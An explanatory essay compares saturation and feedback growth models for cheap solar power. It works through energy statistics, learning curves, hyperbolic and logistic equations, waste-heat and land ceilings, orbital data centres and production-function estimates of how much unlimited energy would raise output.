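# Would cheap solar power level growth off or make it explode? Saturation models and feedback models compared

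## What the question is: solar power and the shapes of growth

Solar panels turn sunlight directly into electricity, and their price has fallen for decades as factories have made more of them. Few dispute this record, but people draw opposite conclusions from it about long-run growth. Some expect energy to become like cheap tap water. People will use as much as they want, other things will become scarce instead, and energy use, and perhaps economic output, will level off. Others expect cheap solar power to run automated factories and laboratories that produce more panels, more machines and better technology, so that growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The price record alone can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about feedback, that is, whether a larger system grows by a larger or a smaller percentage each year.

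### Units and scale

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A 2-kilowatt heater uses 2,000 joules every second, so in half an hour it uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. For the whole world, power is usually measured in terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts) and energy in terawatt-hours (a billion kilowatt-hours each) or exajoules (a billion billion joules each, or about 278 terawatt-hours).

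Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a paper on the physical limits to energy use, start from a world demand of 633 exajoules (EJ) a year. Averaged over the year, that is 20 terawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts per person. They credit the figure to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The IEA's *Context and scenario design* gives 654 EJ for 2024, up from 416 EJ in 2000, while the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 total just above 600 EJ. Gaps of this size are normal, because agencies make different choices about which fuels to count and how to convert them. They hardly matter for questions about growth, since energy use growing at 2 percent a year would rise from the lowest of these recent figures to the highest in under five years.

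Solar power's share depends heavily on whether it is measured against electricity or all energy. Solar panels supplied just over 10 percent of the world's electricity in the first half of 2026, up from 8.9 percent a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). But most of the world's energy is not delivered as electricity. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the British energy think tank Ember, puts solar generation in 2025 at 2,778 terawatt-hours. That is 10 EJ, or an average of 0.32 terawatts, and about 1.6 percent of the world's 633 EJ of energy.

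The 1.6 percent understates solar power's contribution, because the 633 EJ is *primary* energy, which counts the full heat content of coal, oil and gas. Roughly two-thirds of that fossil energy is wasted in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. *Final* energy, the fuel and electricity that reach the customer, came to 452.7 EJ in 2024 in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, and solar power's share of that is a little over 2 percent. Even final energy includes the petrol that a car engine turns into hot exhaust. *Useful* energy is the motion, warmth and light that people want. The IEA's 2026 outlook puts a strong focus on measuring it for the first time, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*.

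How energy use is counted matters for any claim about a plateau. According to the Energy Institute's figures, an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one, so a country that electrifies its cars will record a fall in energy use even if people drive as much as before.

The rated capacity of solar panels can also mislead, because it measures their output in full sun. Night, cloud and winter reduce average output to between a tenth and a quarter of that in most places, so a terawatt of panels produces an average of 100 to 250 gigawatts. Sunlight is plentiful, since the Earth intercepts more than 8,000 times as much energy as people use.

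### Falling costs and energy returns

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described how the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubled. Wright's law generalises this pattern to other products, and the percentage fall in cost per doubling is called the learning rate. If C(1) is the cost of the first unit, the cost after n units is C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). For solar modules the long-run learning rate is about 20 percent, with higher estimates for some periods, which makes b about 0.32. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to 11 percent of its starting level.

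Under Wright's law, cost falls as cumulative production grows, so the yearly decline depends on how fast production doubles. Ember finds that solar generation doubles roughly every three years. If cumulative module production doubles at the same pace, a 20 percent learning rate lowers module prices by about 7 percent a year. If doubling took ten years, the same learning rate would lower them by only about 2 percent a year.

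Doublings also become harder to achieve. Growing from 10 EJ of solar electricity to 633 EJ, the world's current energy use, takes only six doublings, which would cut the price of a module by about three-quarters. Going much further would require either a world that uses far more energy or a long period of replacing worn-out panels. The module is also only part of the cost of solar power, which includes land, wiring, labour and finance. A steady learning rate is therefore consistent with both saturation and explosive growth. It drives growth only if falling prices keep creating enough new demand.

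We can measure the effort of making a solar panel in energy as well as in money. Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy used to build it. A panel that took 1,500 kilowatt-hours to make and yields 1,500 a year has an energy payback time of one year. Energy return on energy invested, or EROI, is the ratio of energy gained to energy used to obtain it. If the same panel lasts 30 years, its EROI is 30.

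Published values of EROI vary widely, partly because analysts disagree about which energy inputs to count (the factory's alone, or also those for the frame, inverter and battery) and about whether a joule of heat counts the same as a joule of electricity. The example divides lifetime electricity output by the energy needed to make the panel, counting both as electricity.

### One equation for several kinds of growth

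A single equation can hold most of the positions in this debate:

dx/dt = r x^(1+e) (1 − x/K)

The quantity x might be solar capacity, energy use or economic output; t is time in years; r sets the pace; K is the ceiling. The number e is the feedback exponent (it has nothing to do with the mathematical constant of the same name, so exponentials appear below as "exp"). Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to read:

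growth rate = r x^e (1 − x/K)

The first part, r x^e, describes how growth depends on size when no ceiling is near. The part in brackets is close to 1 while x is small and falls to zero as x approaches K.

With no ceiling and e set to zero, the growth rate is r whatever the size of x, and the solution is exponential growth, x(t) = x0 exp(rt), where x0 is the starting value. The doubling time is a constant 0.693/r. According to Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, world energy use grew by 2.14 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, which corresponds to a doubling every 32 years.

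Now keep the ceiling away but make e positive. Separating the variables and integrating gives

x(t) = x0 (1 − r e x0^e t)^(−1/e)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t* = 1/(r e x0^e), when x becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is its finite-time singularity. With x0 = 1, r = 0.02 and e = 0.5, the singularity falls in year 100. Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before (29 years, then 21, then 15), so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 100 years.

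With a ceiling and e = 0, the result is logistic growth:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x0 − 1) exp(−rt))

Growth is nearly exponential at first, is fastest in absolute terms at x = K/2, and then slows toward zero. With a ceiling of K = 10 and the same r = 0.02, x reaches half the ceiling in year 110.

| Year | Logistic (e = 0, K = 10) | Exponential (e = 0, no ceiling) | Hyperbolic (e = 0.5, no ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
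| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 75 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 90 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 99 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

All three curves start out growing at about 2 percent a year, and for the first couple of decades they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. A smaller exponent makes them even harder to distinguish. With e = 0.1, the singularity moves out to year 500, and after 50 years x is 2.9, compared with 2.7 for the exponential. Few historical series of world output are accurate enough to show this difference.

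When e is negative, the percentage growth rate falls as the system grows, but there is no ceiling. At e = −1, the system adds the same amount every year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts solar output roughly on that path for now, with about 600 terawatt-hours added in 2026, as in 2025. Sandberg's review of growth models, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a civilisation spreading through space. The volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. If its resources grow in proportion to that volume, e is −1/3, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero while the total grows without limit. A falling percentage growth rate is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling exists, let alone where it is.

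### Two meanings of "singularity"

The singularity at t* is a property of an equation, whereas the "technological singularity" is a much looser family of ideas. The term dates back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and some "essential singularity" in human history. Sandberg sorts the later literature into nine senses, including accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion in which smart machines design smarter ones, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Only one of the nine involves progress going to infinity in finite time, and he finds few, if any, people who think that plausible.

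Either idea can be true without the other. If machine ability improved in a straight line, it would eventually pass a fixed human level, which would be a technological singularity under several definitions, even without acceleration. One of the nine senses of the term is the midpoint of a logistic curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, so someone who firmly expects a plateau could also expect a singularity.

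Several researchers fitted human population to the hyperbola C/(T − t), the case e = 1, which goes to infinity as t approaches T. The fit looked good until about 1970, after which population grew more slowly than the curve predicted.

Some growth theorists have ruled out positive exponents because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold forever to be useful. Equations for gravity also contain singularities, and physicists take those to mark where the theory stops applying. The objection seems right, but it supports predictions of acceleration less than it may appear to. If the equation must fail before year 100, we can't tell from it whether it fails in year 99, at 10,000 times the starting size, or in year 50, at four times. Nearly all the growth in the table's hyperbolic column occurs in the last ten years, where the equation is least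 trustworthy.

### Three things that might level off

A claim that growth will level off needs to specify what is growing. Solar deployment, energy use and economic output can each saturate, and they have recently grown at very different rates. In 2025, solar generation rose by 30 percent, according to Ember. World energy demand rose by 1.3 percent and world output by 3.1 percent, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

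Output can grow without energy use rising if the energy needed per unit of output falls fast enough. With output growing at 3.1 percent a year, energy use would be flat if energy per unit of output fell by about 3 percent a year; in 2025 it fell by nearly 2 percent. Over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold and energy demand six-fold, according to the Energy Institute, so energy demand grew more slowly than output but did not level off. In some regions, energy use has fallen while output grew. The European Union's final energy consumption, for example, fell from 46.0 EJ in 2010 to 40.2 EJ in 2024, according to the IEA, while its economy grew.

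Solar deployment can grow quickly while total energy use stays flat. Solar could grow tenfold, from 10 EJ to 100 EJ, entirely by replacing coal and gas. Deployment can also stall while energy use rises, for instance if grids can't absorb more midday power and nuclear plants or gas turbines meet the extra demand.

Energy use can even rise while output stagnates. Suppose an economy obtains 100 units of energy at an EROI of 10. It uses 10 units to obtain them and has 90 left for everything else. If its EROI drops to 3, it must obtain 135 units and use 45 of them to have the same 90 left. Gross energy use has then risen by 35% without providing any more energy for the rest of the economy.

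### A one-off gain or faster growth

Suppose an economy of size 100 grows at 2 percent a year, and cheap power then raises its productivity once, by 10 percent. After 50 years the economy reaches 296 instead of 269, so it is still 10 percent ahead. Economists call this one-time gain a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. If cheap power raised growth to 3 percent a year, the same economy would reach 438 after 50 years, and its percentage lead would keep growing.

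The two are hard to tell apart while they are happening. If the 10 percent gain arrives gradually over a decade, growth in that decade runs at almost exactly 3 percent, and an observer in year nine cannot tell from the output figures that growth is about to drop back to 2 percent. A solar boom that coincides with ten years of faster growth would therefore be weak evidence about the long run.

In the growth equation, a level effect multiplies x once and leaves r unchanged. It has no further effect if e = 0 and no ceiling is in sight, but if e is positive it also speeds up later growth, because a larger x grows faster. At e = 0.5, a one-off gain of 10 percent raises a growth rate of 2 percent to 2.1 percent from then on, and in the worked example it brings the singularity forward from year 100 to about year 95.

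## Physical ceilings: sunlight, land and waste heat

The ceiling in the growth equation, K, does not yet have a value. For energy use, physical limits give several possible values. These limits are the strongest argument that energy use must eventually level off, since no invention or fall in prices can change how much sunlight reaches the Earth. They are a poor guide to when energy use will level off, and an even worse guide to what economic output will do.

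### How long until energy use matches the sunlight

If energy use starts at D(0) and grows at a constant rate r, it meets a ceiling K when D(0) exp(rt) = K. The time left is therefore

t = k/r, where k = ln(K/D(0))

Nachtrieb and Smith apply this formula to one ceiling after another. The Earth intercepts about 5.5 million EJ of sunlight a year, some 8,600 times present energy use, so k, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 9.1. The Sun's whole output is two billion times larger, but its k is only 30.6. Because of the logarithm, even large errors in the size of a resource have little effect on the result. If a ceiling were ten times higher than expected, growth at 2.1 percent a year would reach it 110 years later.

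If energy use grew by 2.1 percent a year, roughly the average since 1964, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 2460 and the Sun's entire output in about 3480. At 3 percent, the dates would be 2330 and 3050, and at 15 percent, 2090 and 2230.

The 15 percent rate comes from the recent growth of AI's electricity demand, but the formula applies it to all energy use. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or less than 2 EJ. If AI alone grew at 15 percent a year, it would need about 40 years to reach 633 EJ, so the dates at that rate should all be about 40 years later. Nachtrieb and Smith also list forces that could slow the growth of AI's demand well before then, including more expensive electricity and more efficient computing.

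Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar argument before the AI boom. *Can Economic Growth Last?*, a 2011 post on his blog Do the Math, starts from American energy use, which grew by about 2.9 percent a year from 1650. *Limits to economic growth*, his 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, assumes that world energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, a rate he chose because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate, energy use would rise from 18 terawatts to 1,000 terawatts in 2200 and exceed the total sunlight falling on the Earth in just over 400 years.

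Murphy uses this to show that growth at recent rates can't go on for long by the standards of a civilisation, not as a forecast. He thinks energy use is more likely to peak and then decline, possibly within decades, as fossil fuels run down. The arithmetic supports his claim that growth can't continue, but the decline he expects depends on nothing replacing fossil fuels at scale, and cheap solar power is the obvious reason to doubt that.

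### How much heat the planet can shed

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Burning coal or fusing hydrogen releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and the Earth can get rid of the resulting heat only by radiating more infrared light to space. The rate of radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature (measured in kelvins, K, from absolute zero), so the planet warms until it loses heat as fast as it gains it.

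Nachtrieb and Smith place their heat limit where the Earth's surface reaches 373 K, the boiling point of water:

k = ln[(P/D(0)) × ((373/T0)^4 − 1)]

Here P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 3.8 million EJ a year after 30 percent is reflected back to space, and T0 is the starting temperature. They report k = 10, which the formula gives only if T0 is about 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space. Greenhouse gases keep the surface 33 K warmer, at an average of 288 K. In setting their limit, they therefore compare a radiating temperature at the start with a surface temperature at the end.

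Starting from 288 K lowers k to 9.3. Murphy calculates the radiating temperature first and then adds 33 K of greenhouse warming, which gives about 9.5 in the same units. The mismatch moves the date by only 20 to 35 years at 2.1 percent growth.

A more serious weakness is the choice of boiling as the limit, since people would be in trouble long before that. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a study of how long technological civilisations could last on Earth-like planets, use temperatures that matter to living things. Their heat balance, with the Earth's values put in, is

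warming = 288 × [(1 + q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where q is waste heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface and 238 is the absorbed sunlight in the same units. Today q is about 0.04, against 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added, so waste heat is a negligible part of present warming. The first danger mark they discuss is 6 K, at which one set of ecological models shows biodiversity collapsing worldwide. At about 12 K, heat stress would make large areas unlivable for humans and other placental mammals. At about 42 K the Earth would start to lose its water.

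These thresholds are probably too generous, because the formula has no feedbacks from clouds, water vapour or melting ice. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on regional waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre, it gave 0.36 K of warming, while a full climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54 K. The gap may be much wider at higher temperatures. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025), a reply to Murphy by a climate scientist and an economist, cites climate models in which a runaway greenhouse begins once sunlight strengthens by somewhere between 10 and just over 21 percent. The simple formula gives only 7 to 14 K of surface warming for the same extra heat.

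That range corresponds to about 600 to 1,300 times present energy use, or a k of 6.4 to 7.1. A defensible heat limit for fusion, fission and fossil fuels is therefore about 500 to 1,000 times present use, compared with the 22,000 times allowed by Nachtrieb and Smith's formula. The table applies k/r to each threshold, counting from 2026 and rounding to the nearest decade.

| Ceiling on energy use | Multiple of present use | k | Date at 2.1% | Date at 3% | Date at 15% |
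|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K of warming from waste heat | 520 | 6.3 | 2330 | 2240 | 2070 |
| 12 K of warming | 1,100 | 7.0 | 2360 | 2260 | 2070 |
| 42 K of warming | 4,400 | 8.4 | 2430 | 2310 | 2080 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 9.1 | 2460 | 2330 | 2090 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith's heat limit | 22,000 | 10 | 2500 | 2360 | 2090 |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 30.6 | 3480 | 3050 | 2230 |

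Waste heat would limit fusion before its fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith give k of about 20 for the oceans' deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn. That k is far beyond any of the heat limits. In their simulation, fusion still expands until the deuterium runs out around 2200, although their own formula implies that the oceans would boil decades earlier.

### Why solar power adds less heat

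Solar panels differ from fusion because the Earth was going to absorb most of that sunlight anyway. A panel diverts part of it into a wire, and the electricity then turns into heat in a kettle or a computer instead of in the ground under the panel. The planet as a whole gains heat only where a panel soaks up light that the surface would have reflected. For each unit of electricity, the added heat is

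(reflectivity of the surface − reflectivity of the panel) / efficiency of the panel

A square metre of pale desert that receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight and reflects 30 percent of it absorbs 140 watts. A solar panel in its place that reflects 10 percent absorbs 180 watts, which is 40 more. If the panel turns 20 percent of the incoming light into electricity, it also delivers 40 watts, so it adds one unit of heat for each unit of electricity. A fusion plant driving a steam turbine would add two and a half to three units. At 40 percent efficiency the panel would add half a unit, and over dark forest or open water, which reflect little light, it would add almost none.

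Balbi and Lingam consider a perfectly black, perfectly efficient panel on a planet that reflects 30 percent of its sunlight. The added heat is then 30 percent of the energy collected. They call this a lower bound because real panels waste much of what they absorb, but it is one only if the panels replace surfaces as bright as the planet's average. Their heat balance gives a warming of about 27 K if such panels covered the whole Earth and nothing reflected any light. This is an extreme case, because much of the Earth's reflection comes from clouds, which panels on the ground would leave in place.

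People could also offset the darkening by making other surfaces brighter. Shading the planet from space would cool it too, but Balbi and Lingam point out that a shade would take away some of the light the panels need. Abbot and Malani note that for a civilisation that runs on fusion, even blocking all sunlight would delay the heat limit only slightly, because exponentially growing waste heat would soon replace the blocked sunlight.

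### How much of the sunlight panels could catch

Solar power is likely to run short of land before it overheats the planet, at least if people choose the sites with some care. Sunlight at ground level averages roughly 180 watts per square metre over day and night and the seasons. Panels with an efficiency of 20 percent turn that into 36 watts, so supplying the world's 20 terawatts would take about 560,000 square kilometres of panels, which is about the area of France and less than 0.4 percent of the world's land. The gaps between rows in solar farms might double the area needed. If energy use grew by 2.1 percent a year, such panels would cover all the land on Earth in 230 to 270 years.

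Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and long-run growth, made a more ambitious estimate in 2020 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that covering most of the Earth with solar panels, oceans included, could supply about a thousand times present energy use. In his account, clouds, air and the slant of the light reduce the usable sunlight by a factor of about four, which leaves roughly 2,200 times present use. The best laboratory cells had converted 47 percent of concentrated sunlight, and 47 percent of 2,200 is about 1,000.

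Shulman expects complete systems to reach an efficiency of 30 percent or a little more, which would lower the estimate, but his factor-of-four reduction looks too large because about half of the intercepted sunlight reaches the surface. With half the light and 30 percent efficiency, covering three-quarters of the planet again yields about a thousand times present energy use. This ceiling has a k of 6.9, so energy use growing at 2.1 percent a year would reach it around 2350, about a century before it equaled all the intercepted sunlight.

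Most of that area is sea. Floating panels already work on reservoirs, where one analyst put the extra cost at 10 to 15 percent or more. Shulman expects panels on the open ocean to cost even more. He grants that nobody would build on this scale without a vast economic expansion, and that dark panels over ice and snow would warm the planet unless people made other surfaces more reflective. Limited supplies of mined minerals might also slow construction long before the sites ran out.

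### What a ceiling leaves open

Shulman and Murphy agree within an order of magnitude about how much energy the Earth can provide, but they draw opposite conclusions. Murphy concludes from this ceiling that growth is a passing phase, while Shulman points out that civilisation could become much larger before reaching it, and thinks robots and AI might make that happen very quickly.

Physical limits can't show whether the saturation or feedback models are right, because a ceiling sets the level at which growth stops without determining how energy use gets there. In a logistic model with a ceiling (K) of 1,000 times present use and a growth rate (r) of 2.1 percent a year, energy use after 200 years is 63 times today's level, compared with 67 times without a ceiling. Anyone who expects energy use to flatten this century needs a different reason, such as people wanting no more of it.

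The ceilings also apply to energy and not to output. Abbot and Malani link the growth of the two with an identity:

growth of energy use = growth of population + growth of output per person − growth of output per unit of energy

From 1965 to 2020, population grew by an average of 1.54 percent a year and output per person by 1.73 percent, while energy used per unit of output fell by 1.2 percent. Total energy use therefore grew by 2.07 percent a year. If population and energy use both stopped growing but energy used per unit of output kept falling at the same rate, output per person could still rise by 1.2 percent a year. If only population stopped growing, energy use would rise by 0.53 percent a year and would take more than a thousand years to reach the heat limit.

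Murphy replies that output per unit of energy can't keep rising, and he has good evidence from machines. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their electricity into motion. The best LED lamps are within a factor of three of the physical limit on light per watt. He expects much less than a tenfold gain in most uses. At 1 percent a year, a threefold gain takes 110 years, so efficiency gains could support growth for a century or so after energy use stops rising, but hardly for a millennium.

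That leaves growth in things that need little energy, such as counselling or fine art. Murphy supposes that these make up half the economy when energy use levels off, and that total output keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year. The physical half stays the same size, so its share of the economy falls to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would then be almost free relative to incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, since one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of the economy, and any fixed minimum eventually stops output from growing.

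The logic holds if energy's share of the economy has such a minimum, but the outcome depends heavily on its size. Murphy's illustration uses 25 percent, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and the economy then doubles once more, in about 30 years. With a minimum of 1 percent, it would grow fifty-fold over 170 years. Energy's share may already be low. Abbot and Malani estimate that power accounts for about 2 percent of output. A small share also doesn't imply a price near zero, and buying a whole industry is difficult when there are many sellers and governments object.

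By Abbot and Malani's figures, the amount of land in use grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land grew by 3.85 percent. World output therefore rose roughly eightfold on almost the same area. Some early economists, who saw land as the ultimate resource, would have thought that impossible. Fertiliser, pumps and tractors made much of this growth possible, but all of them need energy. It is harder to see what could replace energy, because every physical process uses some.

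Abbot and Malani also try to date the heat limit with a fuller growth model, in which researchers produce ideas and ideas get harder to find. The economy reaches the limit in under 200 years with one setting for how fast ideas get harder to find, but never reaches it with a slightly milder setting. Much of this sensitivity arises because they fix the growth of output in advance, so energy has to make up for any shortfall in ideas. Since energy accounts for only 2 percent of output, covering a 1 percent shortfall takes more than 60 percent extra energy. A real economy would grow more slowly instead. The exercise is a good reason to distrust precise dates, and Abbot and Malani use it to make that point.

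Waste heat would do increasing economic damage well before temperatures reached any boiling point. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* models this heat the way climate economists model carbon emissions, as damage that reduces production. In that model, growth lasts only if people do something about the heat.

### Moving collection into space

A civilisation could keep growing beyond the Earth's limits by leaving the planet. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that a civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors, and Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, call the Sun's full output the Dyson limit. They calculate that energy use growing at 3 percent a year would take about 700 years to rise from the amount of sunlight reaching the Earth to the Dyson limit. The civilisation would then need other stars, and about 320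 years later it would have to expand at the speed of light to keep growing at that rate.

Collecting energy in space gets around the heat limit only if people also use the energy there. Power beamed to Earth ends up as heat that the planet would not otherwise have received, so, as Balbi and Lingam observe, it warms the surface in the same way as fusion. The industries that use the energy would therefore have to move to space. Computing is a natural candidate because its product is data, which can be sent to Earth without shipping any mass.

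Companies have begun to try this. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (AFP, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). The approval is conditional, and the commission deferred part of the application (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). SpaceX must have its first unit in orbit by November 2033 and the complete constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). A week after the approval, the chip company Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

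Orbital data centers would still use far less power than the physical ceilings allow. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gives a power draw of 150 kilowatts for the satellite design that SpaceX showed in June. A million of these satellites would draw 150 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of world energy use and less than half the average output of the world's solar panels in 2025.

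Actual hardware is at a much earlier stage. On October 1 Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four AI chips, which it will run for only 15 minutes at a time because the satellite sheds heat slowly (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). Cooling looks more like an engineering problem than a new ceiling. A flat radiator at 300 K gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so shedding 150 kilowatts takes around 160 square metres of radiator, less than the area of the solar array that supplies the power. Radiation can also cause errors in the chips, a problem Google's satellite is meant to study.

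Cost may be the larger obstacle. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate from the investment firm ARK Invest that SpaceX has cut launch costs by about 95 percent since 2008, to around $1,000 per kilogram. Ordinary solar panels weigh about 50 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching one kilowatt of them would cost about $50,000, hundreds of times what they cost on the ground. Near-constant sunlight in orbit would raise their yearly output to four to ten times what it is on the ground. Arrays built for space are much lighter, but the launch price would still have to fall a long way before cheap panels made cheap power in orbit.

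## Economic limits: why cheap energy may raise output only once

Solar panels over three-quarters of the planet could supply about a thousand times present energy use. In a standard economic model, that much energy would make the world only about 70 percent richer, because energy is one input among several and the others soon run short. A bakery with free electricity still needs bakers, ovens, flour and a shop, and electricity beyond what its ovens can use won't produce more bread. Output could still grow for other reasons, such as better technology, but cheap energy would stop adding much to it long before all the available sunlight was in use.

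### Ten times the energy

Economists describe the way inputs combine with a production function, an equation that gives output from the quantities of inputs. A common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × E^0.05 × K^0.35 × L^0.60

Y is output, E is energy, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. If markets are competitive, each exponent equals that input's share of total costs, so energy here accounts for 5 percent of costs. Multiplying E by ten while holding everything else fixed raises output by about 12 percent (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12).

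A richer economy then builds more machines. If people save a constant fraction of their income, capital eventually grows in proportion to output. With both measured as multiples of their starting levels, K = Y, and so

Y = 10^0.05 × Y^0.35

Y^0.65 = 10^0.05

Y = 10^(0.05/0.65) = 1.19

The gain rises to 19 percent and stops there, so it is a level effect. A thousandfold increase in energy raises output by 41 percent at first and 70 percent after capital has adjusted. At its 2025 growth rate, the world economy would grow by about 70 percent in 17 years.

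To raise the growth rate for longer, energy use would have to keep rising. If it rose by 10 percent a year, it would add a little under 0.8 percentage points to annual output growth and reach the thousandfold ceiling in 72 years.

The 5 percent share is probably low for the world today. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* puts energy spending at "as much as 10%" of world GDP. *The evolution and implications of national energy cost shares* (Agnolucci, De Lipsis and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 8.7 percent across 90 countries in 2015, down from 10.3 percent in 2005. The share also varies with fuel prices. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy put it at 6.5 percent in 2021 and expected more than 13 percent in 2022, according to Mining Weekly's *Energy costs set to reach record 13% of global GDP this year*. Americans spend a smaller share. *The Shrinking Economic Weight of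 Energy* (Pielke, 2026) puts their 2024 spending at about 1.9 percent of GDP on electricity and about the same on gasoline, natural gas and coal combined.

### When energy can't stand in for other things

The Cobb-Douglas function is generous to energy. It sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, so energy keeps its 5 percent share however plentiful it becomes, and every further tenfold increase is worth another 12 percent. A more general function lets the elasticity, σ, take other values:

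Y = [0.95 X^φ + 0.05 E^φ]^(1/φ), where φ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here X is a bundle of capital and labour. With σ = 0.5, φ is −1 and the equation becomes

Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05/E)

If X stays at 1 and E grows without limit, the second term vanishes and output approaches 1/0.95 = 1.053. Unlimited energy therefore raises output by only about 5 percent, and ten times the energy already raises it by 4.7 percent. The table shows how this gain varies with energy's share and the elasticity.

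| Gain in output | Share 2% | Share 5% | Share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the energy, elasticity 1 | 5% | 12% | 26% |
| The same, after capital adjusts | 7% | 19% | 43% |
| Unlimited energy, elasticity 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| The same, after capital adjusts | 3% | 8% | 19% |

These figures are based on the workers and machines in today's energy industry staying there. If free energy let them move to other work, the gain would rise from 5 percent to about 11 percent, before any additional capital was built.

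Losing energy lowers output much more than gaining energy raises it. With σ = 0.5 and a 5 percent share, a 90 percent cut in energy lowers output by 31 percent, compared with 11 percent in the Cobb-Douglas case. If energy use stayed fixed while capital and labour grew without limit, output could never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times its present level.

Most estimates of σ fall below 1. Agnolucci and colleagues studied how energy's share of costs responded to its price in up to 142 countries between 1980 and 2019. A 10 percent price rise would raise the share by 10 percent if firms couldn't change their energy use at all, and would leave it unchanged if the elasticity were 1. They found a rise of about 8 percent within the year, which implies an elasticity of 0.18. The implied long-run elasticity was 0.31 before 2000 and 0.61 afterwards. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) gives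 a range of 0.27 to 0.68, depending on how the inputs are grouped. With elasticities in that range and an energy share of 5 percent, unlimited energy would raise output by 2 to 12 percent before capital adjusted.

All of these estimates come from ordinary price swings, and no one has observed how an economy responds when energy falls to a tenth of its present price. The elasticity can also change. Agnolucci and colleagues think it doubled because years of high prices led firms to invent ways of saving energy. Firms might also invent new uses for energy if prices stayed very low for years.

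### Hulten's theorem and large changes

The link between an input's cost share and its importance doesn't depend on any particular production function. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy,

% change in the whole economy's productivity = (industry's sales / GDP) × % change in the industry's productivity

for small changes. If energy sales are 5 percent of GDP, producing energy 1 percent more efficiently makes the whole economy 0.05 percent more productive. Firms have already arranged their inputs as well as they can, so rearranging them after a small improvement gains almost nothing. What they gain is 1 percent off the energy bill.

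After a large improvement, rearranging matters a great deal, and energy's share of costs changes. In the example with σ = 0.5, the share falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent when energy becomes ten times as plentiful, and rises to 9.5 percent when energy is halved. For the tenfold increase, Hulten's rule with the share fixed at 5 percent gives the Cobb-Douglas answer, a 12 percent rise in output. Letting the share fall as energy becomes more plentiful gives a rise of 4.7 percent.

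Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend the theorem to cover such changes. They point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 percent of American GDP, so Hulten's rule treats losing a large part of either as equally bad, which few people would believe. When they allowed for the rise in oil's share during the shocks of the 1970s, their estimate of the damage went from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. For good news the correction runs the other way, because spending shifts towards whatever has *not* become cheap. They calculate that such shifts took 20 percentage points off American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014. (The same weak-link problem comes up with automation.)

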